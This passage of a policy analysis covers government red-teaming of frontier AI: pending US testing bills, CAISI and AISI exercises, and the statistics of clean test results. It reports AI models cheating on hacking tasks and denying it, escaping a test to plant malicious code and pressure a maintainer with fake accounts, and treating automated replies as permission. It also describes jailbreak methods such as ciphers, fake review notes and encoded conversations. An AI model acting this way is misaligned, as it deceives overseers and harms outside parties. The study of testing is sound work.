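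The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would make the government responsible for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market. A developer that did not take part could not deploy its model, but a bad result would not automatically block the release. LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, says the department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. Fines for non-compliance would start at $1 million a day. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so it would not cover some models that the EU presumes to carry systemic risk.

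Senate leaders have also discussed giving the government power to stop model releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers a legal duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

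One dispute in those talks was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges". A framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would use both. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who suggested that officials with national-security expertise might test whether models can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. Outside firms might test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. NIST would set the standards, and testing would be continuous. Cantwell has not yet decided how to enforce the framework.

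| Proposal | Who would test or check | Who could stop a release | When duties would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private organisations with a government licence | The government, by emergency order, with court review | Partly after rules that officials have 180 days to write |
| SAFE AI Act | Outsiders who check the developer's work | The government, in an emergency | No date in the sponsors' November announcement |
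| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | A developer that doesn't take part can't deploy | Programme due 90 days after enactment |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | In dispute | The government, with a right to go to court | No published text |
| Cantwell framework | Government and outside firms | Not settled | No legislative text |

None of the proposals clearly requires every frontier model to pass a test before release. Even the strictest mostly combine mandatory checks with a power to intervene when something looks seriously wrong.

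### What a mandate would add

The most common argument for a mandate is that voluntary commitments don't cover enough. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate that leading AI companies' voluntary transparency commitments were a step forward but reached "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them, publicly or internally.

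How much coverage a mandate would add depends on which developers and models voluntary testing misses now. In the fictional example from the previous section, universal participation barely helped when 90% of models were already in the programme, but it doubled the number of flaws removed when only half were. The leading American developers already work with CAISI, so a law that covered only their public releases might add little. The gains would come from covering developers that refuse to take part, and from covering in-house models, where voluntary access works worst.

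Another reason for a mandate is fairness between companies. If Halyard's developer gives government testers 30 days and its rival gives them none, Halyard's developer may lose a month of sales. It will then be tempted to offer less time for its next model. A mandate removes this disadvantage by making the rival wait too. This may be partly why a large developer would support compulsory reviews, although it can also afford them more easily than a small one.

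A mandate would also stop developers from withdrawing when the results become inconvenient. A company is most likely to stop cooperating with a voluntary programme when it has a dangerous model and a strong commercial reason to release it, which is when the government most needs access. Governments can withdraw too. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office, and a future president could do the same to Executive Order 14409, whereas repealing a statute requires Congress.

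Supporters' strongest reply is that the voluntary approach already exists. CAISI and AISI could start testing without waiting for a legislature to agree on definitions, which Congress has not done. A federal law could also be worse than none if it overrode the states' reporting laws and put little in their place. To address this risk, the letter to the Senate calls for any federal standard to be a minimum that states can exceed.

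### Delay and competition with China

Testing delays a model's release, and the delay can itself reduce safety. If Halyard's successor is better at resisting instructions hidden in web pages, each week of review keeps people on the older, more vulnerable model for another week. Hospitals and power companies might also want to use the new model to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

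Legislators could reduce these drawbacks. Testing could start before the model is finished, and minor updates could skip the full process. Selected defenders could get early access, as under Executive Order 14409, although there they get the model only after the government's 30 days. Even with these measures, if testers need a month with the final version, someone has to wait a month or accept a less thorough test.

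Opponents of a mandate also worry that American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones. How serious this is depends on what the law delays. During a 30-day wait before public release, a company loses some revenue and user feedback, but its researchers can keep using the model and building the next one. Requiring approval before internal use or training would slow research directly and could hurt the company's competitive position much more.

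Supporters of a mandate face an awkward tradeoff, because the version that does least damage to American competitiveness leaves companies free to use untested models internally, where some of the most worrying risks are. They could reasonably answer that a stolen or uncontrolled American model could hurt the United States, just as a Chinese lead could. China also regulates the release of its own public AI services, so American companies' Chinese competitors face rules too. But those rules concern different risks, and they don't show that an American review would burden American companies only slightly.

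A mandate can apply to any model sold in a market, as the EU's does, so that foreign companies face the same test as domestic ones. Such a mandate is much harder to enforce when a foreign developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

### When the tester runs out of time

A deadline for government testing protects developers from waiting indefinitely, but it can also weaken the testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it failed to finish in time, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to complete its evaluations.

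Government testing could quickly go wrong even if CAISI appeared to have plenty of capacity. Suppose CAISI has two testing teams, each team needs 21 days to evaluate a model, and the legal deadline is 30 days after submission. The two teams could complete about 34 evaluations a year, and five developers releasing four models each would need only 20.

But companies often release models close together because they are competing. If all five submitted a model on the same day, the two teams would finish the first two evaluations on day 21. They would finish the next two on day 42, twelve days after the deadline, and the fifth on day 63. Three of the five developers could therefore legally release models without a completed evaluation.

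Congress could make the developers wait instead, but then the fifth would lose more than two months through no fault of its own. CAISI could also shorten the tests. With two teams, it would have to finish each evaluation in ten days to test all five models in time, and the tests would probably miss more. With a third team, two models would still be untested on day 21, and their evaluations would finish too late, on day 42. Testing all five on time at full length would require five teams, some of which would have little to do for much of the year.

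Private testers may be part of the solution for busy periods. The Institute for Security and Technology is sceptical of relying on them from the start. It notes that there are only about five frontier labs, and argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the government to go first, then gradually hand over work to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach, and its timetable depends on qualified firms appearing soon after the government starts issuing licences.

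Weak state capacity is a good reason not to pass a testing law without funding it, but a less convincing reason to keep testing voluntary, since CAISI needs the same skilled people either way. A staff shortage is easier to hide in a voluntary programme, because testers can quietly decline to examine a model and no law requires a record of the omission.

### Compliance without safety

The last objection is that companies will learn to satisfy the law without making anything safer. A developer required to "conduct adversarial testing" could run a few thousand standard attacks, file the results and do nothing more. Its lawyers might prefer this, since a more thorough test could produce an embarrassing record.

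Detailed rules can make this worse. If the law lists twenty attacks, the developer has a strong incentive to train Halyard against those twenty. Article 55 is meant to avoid the problem by requiring methods that reflect the state of the art, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027. As a result, the developer can't be sure what the law requires, and the AI Office has to know the field well enough to recognise an outdated test.

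Voluntary testing can be just as uninformative, because a company that wants only good publicity can choose an easy test and announce the result. A legal duty at least lets an official demand the records and reject poor work, but it isn't worth much unless the official can also send in different testers. The EU has had the power to do this since August. The FRONTIER Act would rely on an Under Secretary to supervise licensed firms, but no one has been appointed to the post and the firms do not have licences yet.

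## How government red-teaming is done and what it has found

Nearly all public evidence about government red-teaming comes from the two voluntary programmes, CAISI's in the United States and AISI's in Britain, because the EU AI Office's powers are so new.

### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose AISI is about to test Halyard. The institute's staff have to choose a threat first, because a biologist who can judge an answer about viruses usually can't judge an attack on a company network. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the skills a model would need to evade human control, and the strength of safeguards. Halyard's benchmark scores make hacking an easy choice.

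AISI and the developer then agree on access, including which versions of Halyard the testers will get, which internal documents they can read and how long they have.

Developers usually send the version that customers will get and one with its refusals removed. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that developers frequently send models to CAISI without their usual guardrails.

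The testers then carry out elicitation on the unprotected version of Halyard. They give it better tools, rewrite its instructions and let it work for longer, which can change the result a lot. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and split up a job. The model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, it could solve a quarter of the tasks while processing only about 13% as much text as it needed with an unimproved one.

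The testers then attack the safeguards on the protected version. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many forbidden requests. They also compare the answers they get through jailbreaks with those of the unprotected version, because a jailbreak that produces vague or wrong instructions is much less dangerous.

When an attack works, the testers report it to the developer. The developer's engineers decide how serious the flaw is and fix it, perhaps by rewriting code, retraining a filter or banning suspicious accounts sooner. The testers then attack the repaired version, and the process repeats. In the summer of 2025, AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week for this work, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

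### What each level of access adds

A tester who uses the public interface learns whether an ordinary attacker could get a harmful answer. But when an attack fails, the tester can't see which protection stopped it or how close it came to succeeding. The developer may also ban the tester's account partway through testing.

OpenAI switched off its account bans while AISI was testing, which made the work more efficient. A real attacker would have had to avoid the bans, so some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for a criminal to find. A government that wants to know how exposed the public is should repeat its best attacks under ordinary conditions.

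Internal documents save government testers time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave them, including the design of its safeguards, the flaws it already knew about and the specific requests it prohibits. With this information, the testers could skip the obvious attacks and concentrate on the parts that looked weak.

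Anthropic also let the testers see live scores from its classifiers, separate programs that detect harmful conversations. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a tester's first attempt scores 0.9 and the second 0.6. Both are blocked and would look identical without the scores, but the tester now knows to develop the second. OpenAI gave AISI similar access by letting it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

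AISI could also have individual OpenAI protections switched off. This helps because one protection can hide the weakness of another. If a system's first filter blocks nearly everything, nobody would discover that the second barely works until an attacker got past the first.

The deepest access is to a model's weights, with which a government could run the model on its own machines, retrain it and watch its internal activity. Neither company mentions weights among the things it shared in 2025. AISI has experimented with this kind of access by trying to detect models that it had told to underperform. On small models, detectors that used internal activity worked well even on hard tasks, while monitors that used only the model's text became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated job.

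Anthropic concluded that deeper access leads to more sophisticated discoveries. This is plausible, but neither company reports how the same testers performed against the same system with less access, which would show how much access matters.

### The flaws disclosed in September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. These are the best-documented cases of government testers finding a flaw that a developer then fixed.

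CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the publicly released version. It found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. At first its staff thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. But when they combined the vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack, in which malicious content takes over an agent, the combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

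OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. The case is strong evidence that a government team can find serious flaws in a product its developer has already tested. It also supports the argument of Sinha and colleagues that AI red-teaming and ordinary computer security belong together, since the attack needed both. But CAISI found the flaws after the launch, so customers had already been exposed. OpenAI does not report how many attempts the 50% figure is based on or whether CAISI attacked the repaired product.

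AISI instead tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules or to train its classifiers further. AISI also found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check, and OpenAI corrected them.

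This case covers more of the process than CAISI's does, because AISI attacked the system again after OpenAI had strengthened it. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who set off that many. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before.

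It is harder to tell how much of the improvement would have happened without AISI, because OpenAI also ran three campaigns of safeguard testing, which took more than 5,000 hours. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used the findings to make fixes before the product launched. Nobody has published a comparison of what each group found.

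CAISI and AISI attacked several versions of the classifiers that protected Anthropic models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic describes five kinds of finding and a different response to each. For example, testers got past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this vulnerability. Testers also succeeded by disguising requests with ciphers, which led Anthropic to improve its detection. Breaking up harmful text and scattering the pieces through innocent material worked too, and Anthropic adjusted its filters.

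The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded whole conversations so that the classifiers did not recognise them. This led to a bigger change, because Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that code. A redesign is more likely to last than a patch, because an attacker can't defeat it just by switching to a similar code. Anthropic was still working on the fifth finding when it published its account. The testers had built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic said it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

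Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative. The two agencies confirmed them only in general terms. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a short notice from NIST both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The vulnerability reports are not public. OpenAI explains how it fixed "some" of the flaws AISI reported, but outsiders can't check how serious the rest were or whether OpenAI fixed them.

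### How much harder safeguards have become to break

AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023 and has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has attacked. The time needed to find one is therefore more informative than whether AISI succeeds. AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first with an already public method. Breaking the second took a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

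The improvement is large, but a well-funded group could still easily pay for seven hours of expert work. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of the attack rose from about $33 to $1,400. The improvement probably helps more against people without expertise, who AISI expects would take far longer. Anyone attempting the attack through an ordinary account would also risk a ban.

The comparison also has serious limits. AISI does not name the two systems, so they may come from companies with different safeguards as well as from different dates. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against unusually well. AISI found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects, and some recent systems still failed against simple jailbreaks that anyone could look up. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences.

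Government testing may have contributed to the improvement, since the companies strengthened their biological safeguards while AISI was attacking them. But the companies also had their own reasons to strengthen them. In CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, Md Raz, a PhD student at New York University, said commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. He thought coding tools were less restrictive about what they helped with.

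The ten-minute and seven-hour figures are at least a year old, and AISI has not published a clear successor. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If machines can do most of the searching for jailbreaks, expert hours will be a less useful measure, and AISI will also need to report computing costs and how many warnings an attack sets off.

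### AISI's hacking tests in 2026

AISI's tests of hacking ability measure a danger rather than find a bug that someone can fix. The results have changed very quickly. The December 2025 trends report described models struggling to break into a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The range had nine hidden markers. Models could often find the easiest of the first three, but they rarely found the next two.

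In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. AISI then built harder simulations with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had been through a security review.

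On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 out of 12 times. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

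An error in the test set-up gave the model a head start, and no security staff were watching the network, though a real company might have them. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result does not apply to the public versions.

No developer can fix a result like this with a patch, but other people can act on it. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The chain from coverage to fix leaves out this kind of public knowledge benefit. The benefit depends on organisations improving their defences, and nobody has yet measured whether they have.

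AISI has also tested whether models obey limits. In July 2026 it tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that pre-deployment tests showed that several properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model were weakening. This affects a protection many developers rely on, which is using one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning.

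### The test that reached real people

AISI made its most surprising finding of 2026 by accident. On 25 July it started an evaluation in which models had to break into three connected simulated networks. It gave them real internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the classifiers meant to block hacking. In the instructions, AISI listed the networks the models were allowed to attack but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet.

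Some of the models went outside the simulation. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 such events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public view. More seriously, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to AISI (2026), which found that no real-world harm resulted.

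AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluations could resume. For about two months, AISI had reduced coverage of one of the most worrying threats while companies kept releasing models.

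The accident led to a better test. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI checked whether it would behave the same way, this time using another language model to simulate everything GPT-6 Astra saw. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), no action could reach a real system. AISI asked the model only to complete a hacking exercise, but in 29.2% of runs it carried out a full attack on a software project outside the exercise. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although AISI gave GPT-5.5 fewer tests.

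AISI also tried telling the model more plainly that anything not on the list was out of bounds. In the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A company that uses such an agent should write better instructions. But an 8% failure rate is still far too high for an agent with access to real systems, even if the classifiers AISI had switched off would stop some of the attacks.

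GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the message. AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it had noticed that it was in a simulation. It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed anything in response to the test.

AISI does not receive every new model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would give AISI its new models. AISI published its GPT-6 Astra results three days later, so OpenAI had not ended its access completely.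 But the Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and AISI can't tell the public whether Anthropic's latest models would do as well.

### CAISI's 40 evaluations and the Chinese models

The Next Web reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a lot of testing for an office with fewer than 200 staff. Around the same time, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to join OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access to their models.

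The count of 40 tests is evidence of coverage, but not of how many flaws CAISI found or what anyone did about them. The Next Web presumes that the results informed policy decisions, but it doesn't identify any. For most of the tests, the public doesn't know which model CAISI tested, what threat it tested for or what it found.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI is part of a department that promotes American industry, so it would be useful for an independent team to repeat the tests.

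In 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American models. AISI also tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so a government can test them without the developer's permission. But it has little hope of getting flaws fixed. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's refusals and that the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. Tests of open models are mostly useful as a warning. If these models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one may match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and power companies could use the time before then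 to improve their defences.

### Competitions and public exercises

In 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition with AISI in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against each agent.

About 3% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance, an attacker who made 21 attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and copy what works, so a skilled attacker might need fewer.

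AISI also used the competition to test whether more capable models are safer. It compared the agents' resistance to attack with their scores on a science benchmark and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A government therefore can't assume that the next generation of models will be more resistant without extra work on safeguards. The published results document the flaws but not how many of them the developers later repaired.

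The US and Singaporean governments have tried public exercises with less technical aims. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. The first, part of a NIST pilot programme, was open to any adult living in the United States. Its 457 participants tried to make three language models misbehave in everyday roles, for example by giving harmful food advice as a meal planner or revealing the endings of films.

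The organisers invited some of the 30 best performers to a second exercise, at a security conference in October 2024. Participants attacked office software and other AI products that four companies had submitted, and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for testers. The third exercise, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and their languages. Singapore is using the data to develop new tests.

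These exercises can find problems that a team of security experts in London or Washington would probably miss, such as an insult that only speakers of one language would recognise. They are less suitable for testing whether a model can help make a weapon, because the organisers could not safely share the necessary knowledge with hundreds of volunteers. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the approach produces meaningful results, but they do not report how many flaws the participants found or how many the companies fixed.

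### Which results led to a fix or changed a release

The table places the main results on the chain from coverage to a lasting fix.

| Test | Who published the result | What testers found | Reported fix | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Two flaws that allowed a takeover | Within one business day; no retest reported | None, as the product was already public |
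| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | OpenAI | More than a dozen reports | Several fixes, with repeated retesting | Safeguards changed around two launches |
| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic | Five kinds of weakness | Patches and one redesign | Unclear which fixes came before launch |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra's obedience to limits | AISI | Attacks outside the task in 29.2% of runs | Clearer instructions helped in the test | None known |
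| AISI's Zero Energy range | AISI | Very strong hacking ability | Not a flaw with a simple fix | None known |
| CAISI on DeepSeek's models | CAISI | Weak safeguards | None known | None, as the weights were already public |
| Gray Swan competition | Gray Swan and AISI | All 22 agents broken | None known | None known |

The best evidence that government testing has changed a release comes from AISI's work with OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with stronger biological safeguards, partly because of what AISI found. None of these results shows that a government test delayed or stopped a release. However, a company would have little reason to announce such a delay or cancellation, and most of CAISI's work is unpublished.

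In the spring of 2026, the White House opposed a wider release of Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to a small group of partners. The Next Web does not connect this opposition to any CAISI test. Anthropic had announced that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so officials may not have needed their own test to be worried.

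## What it proves when testers find nothing

In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often carried out a full attack on an outside software project. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested it fewer times. A company that wanted to use GPT-5.5 could read this result as evidence that the model stays within its limits, or as a sign that AISI hadn't tested it enough.

Anyone who concludes that a model is safe enough because testers found no serious problem is assuming that the testers tried hard enough, that they tried the right things, that the model behaved as it normally would, and that the system they tested is the one people will use. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the test may have missed a real problem, which is called a false negative. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and that people often treat it as a guarantee anyway.

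### How many clean attempts are enough

Suppose testers ask Halyard to help with a break-in 300 times and it refuses every time. The true success rate of such requests could be zero, but it could also be one in a thousand. At that rate, all 300 attempts would still fail about 74% of the time.

Call the success rate p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find out how high p could plausibly be, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

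(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 attempts with no successes, the upper bound is about 1%. If the real rate were that high, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
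| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which may be much lower. Nor does it mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, since that probability would depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm. It would be fine for a chatbot that sometimes reveals a film's ending, but terrible for one that sometimes explains how to culture a dangerous virus. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean attempts. A program could send that many chat messages, but if each attempt were a simulated network attack that cost $50 in computing, about what GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost, the total would be $150 million.

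### When 300 attempts are really ten

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they rarely are. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, runs each of its tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR would have learned almost nothing from a seventh try at a task GPT-5 had failed all six times.

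Attacks on safeguards probably follow a similar pattern. Suppose the 300 requests to Halyard were ten basic ideas, each reworded 30 times. If all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

If the rewordings are only partly alike, a standard formula for clustered samples puts the effective number of attempts at roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of rewordings per idea and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 19, and the bound is about 14%. Testers can't work out ρ from a clean run, because the results don't vary when every attempt fails. They have to guess it or take it from tests of other models.

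Real attackers also don't pick their attempts at random. They drop what fails and build on what nearly works, and they can automate the search. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes a method that searches for strings of characters that make a model answer a forbidden request when added to the end of it. The same string can work on several models. Once somebody posts one online, anyone can copy it, so the average success rate in the original test hardly matters, even if only one random attempt in 10,000 would have hit the flaw.

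Spelda and Stritecky also borrow an argument about ordinary software to explain why more testing can't close the gap completely. A program with 30 yes-or-no branches can have more than a billion paths. Testers can try only some of them, so any claim about the rest depends on an assumption about where the errors are. A language model accepts almost any text, so it's even harder to test fully. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that red-teaming can't provide dependable guarantees. That seems right, but governments regularly act on evidence that falls well short of a guarantee.

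### Whether the testers tried hard enough

AISI raised one model's hacking score by nearly ten percentage points just by spending two weeks on better tools. A study of a different ability shows how easily testers can miss weak elicitation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use by showing them transcripts and asking questions about each one. An earlier team had picked its questions because they worked well on GPT-4.1. *EvalDetectBench* found that questions effective on one model could do little better than chance on another, and that nobody could know in advance which models a fixed set would suit. A team that reused the old questions would have underestimated some models' ability without any sign of the error.

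Good testing also takes time. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory should take a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and staff have to check whether the model cheated. They also check whether the model had enough computing power, since a model that runs out partway through looks just like one that can't do the task. A two-week evaluation covers only one kind of ability and takes up nearly half of the 30 days that developers can offer under Executive Order 14409.

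Sometimes testers have found no problem only because nobody looked. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a METR result, and METR says it can't promise to cover every notable release.

### When test teams disagree

If a clean result were reliable, a second team with the same evidence should usually agree with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checked one of Anthropic's risk assessments using a private version of the company's August report and a lot of other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

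Deep access did not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

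Teams can also disagree because they score the same answers differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open models and varied how they introduced each request, for example by saying that the situation was real. When they scored the answers by keyword, they found that the introduction made a significant difference in one of 140 comparisons, but when they used a language model as the judge, they found 21. A team that had used only keywords could have honestly reported that the introduction had almost no effect.

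### Abilities that outgrow the tests

A test can also fail because the model has become too good for it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

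Suppose a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours. Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, would have been exempt, even though METR's data could not rule out a figure well above 40. The model's developer could have truthfully said that independent testers had not found a dangerous level of ability.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

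Much of the difficulty comes from tasks that require judgement, which no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one such task, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. A government that wants to know when AI can do research without human help will have to rely partly on people's opinions of the models' work, and those opinions may lag behind changes in the models.

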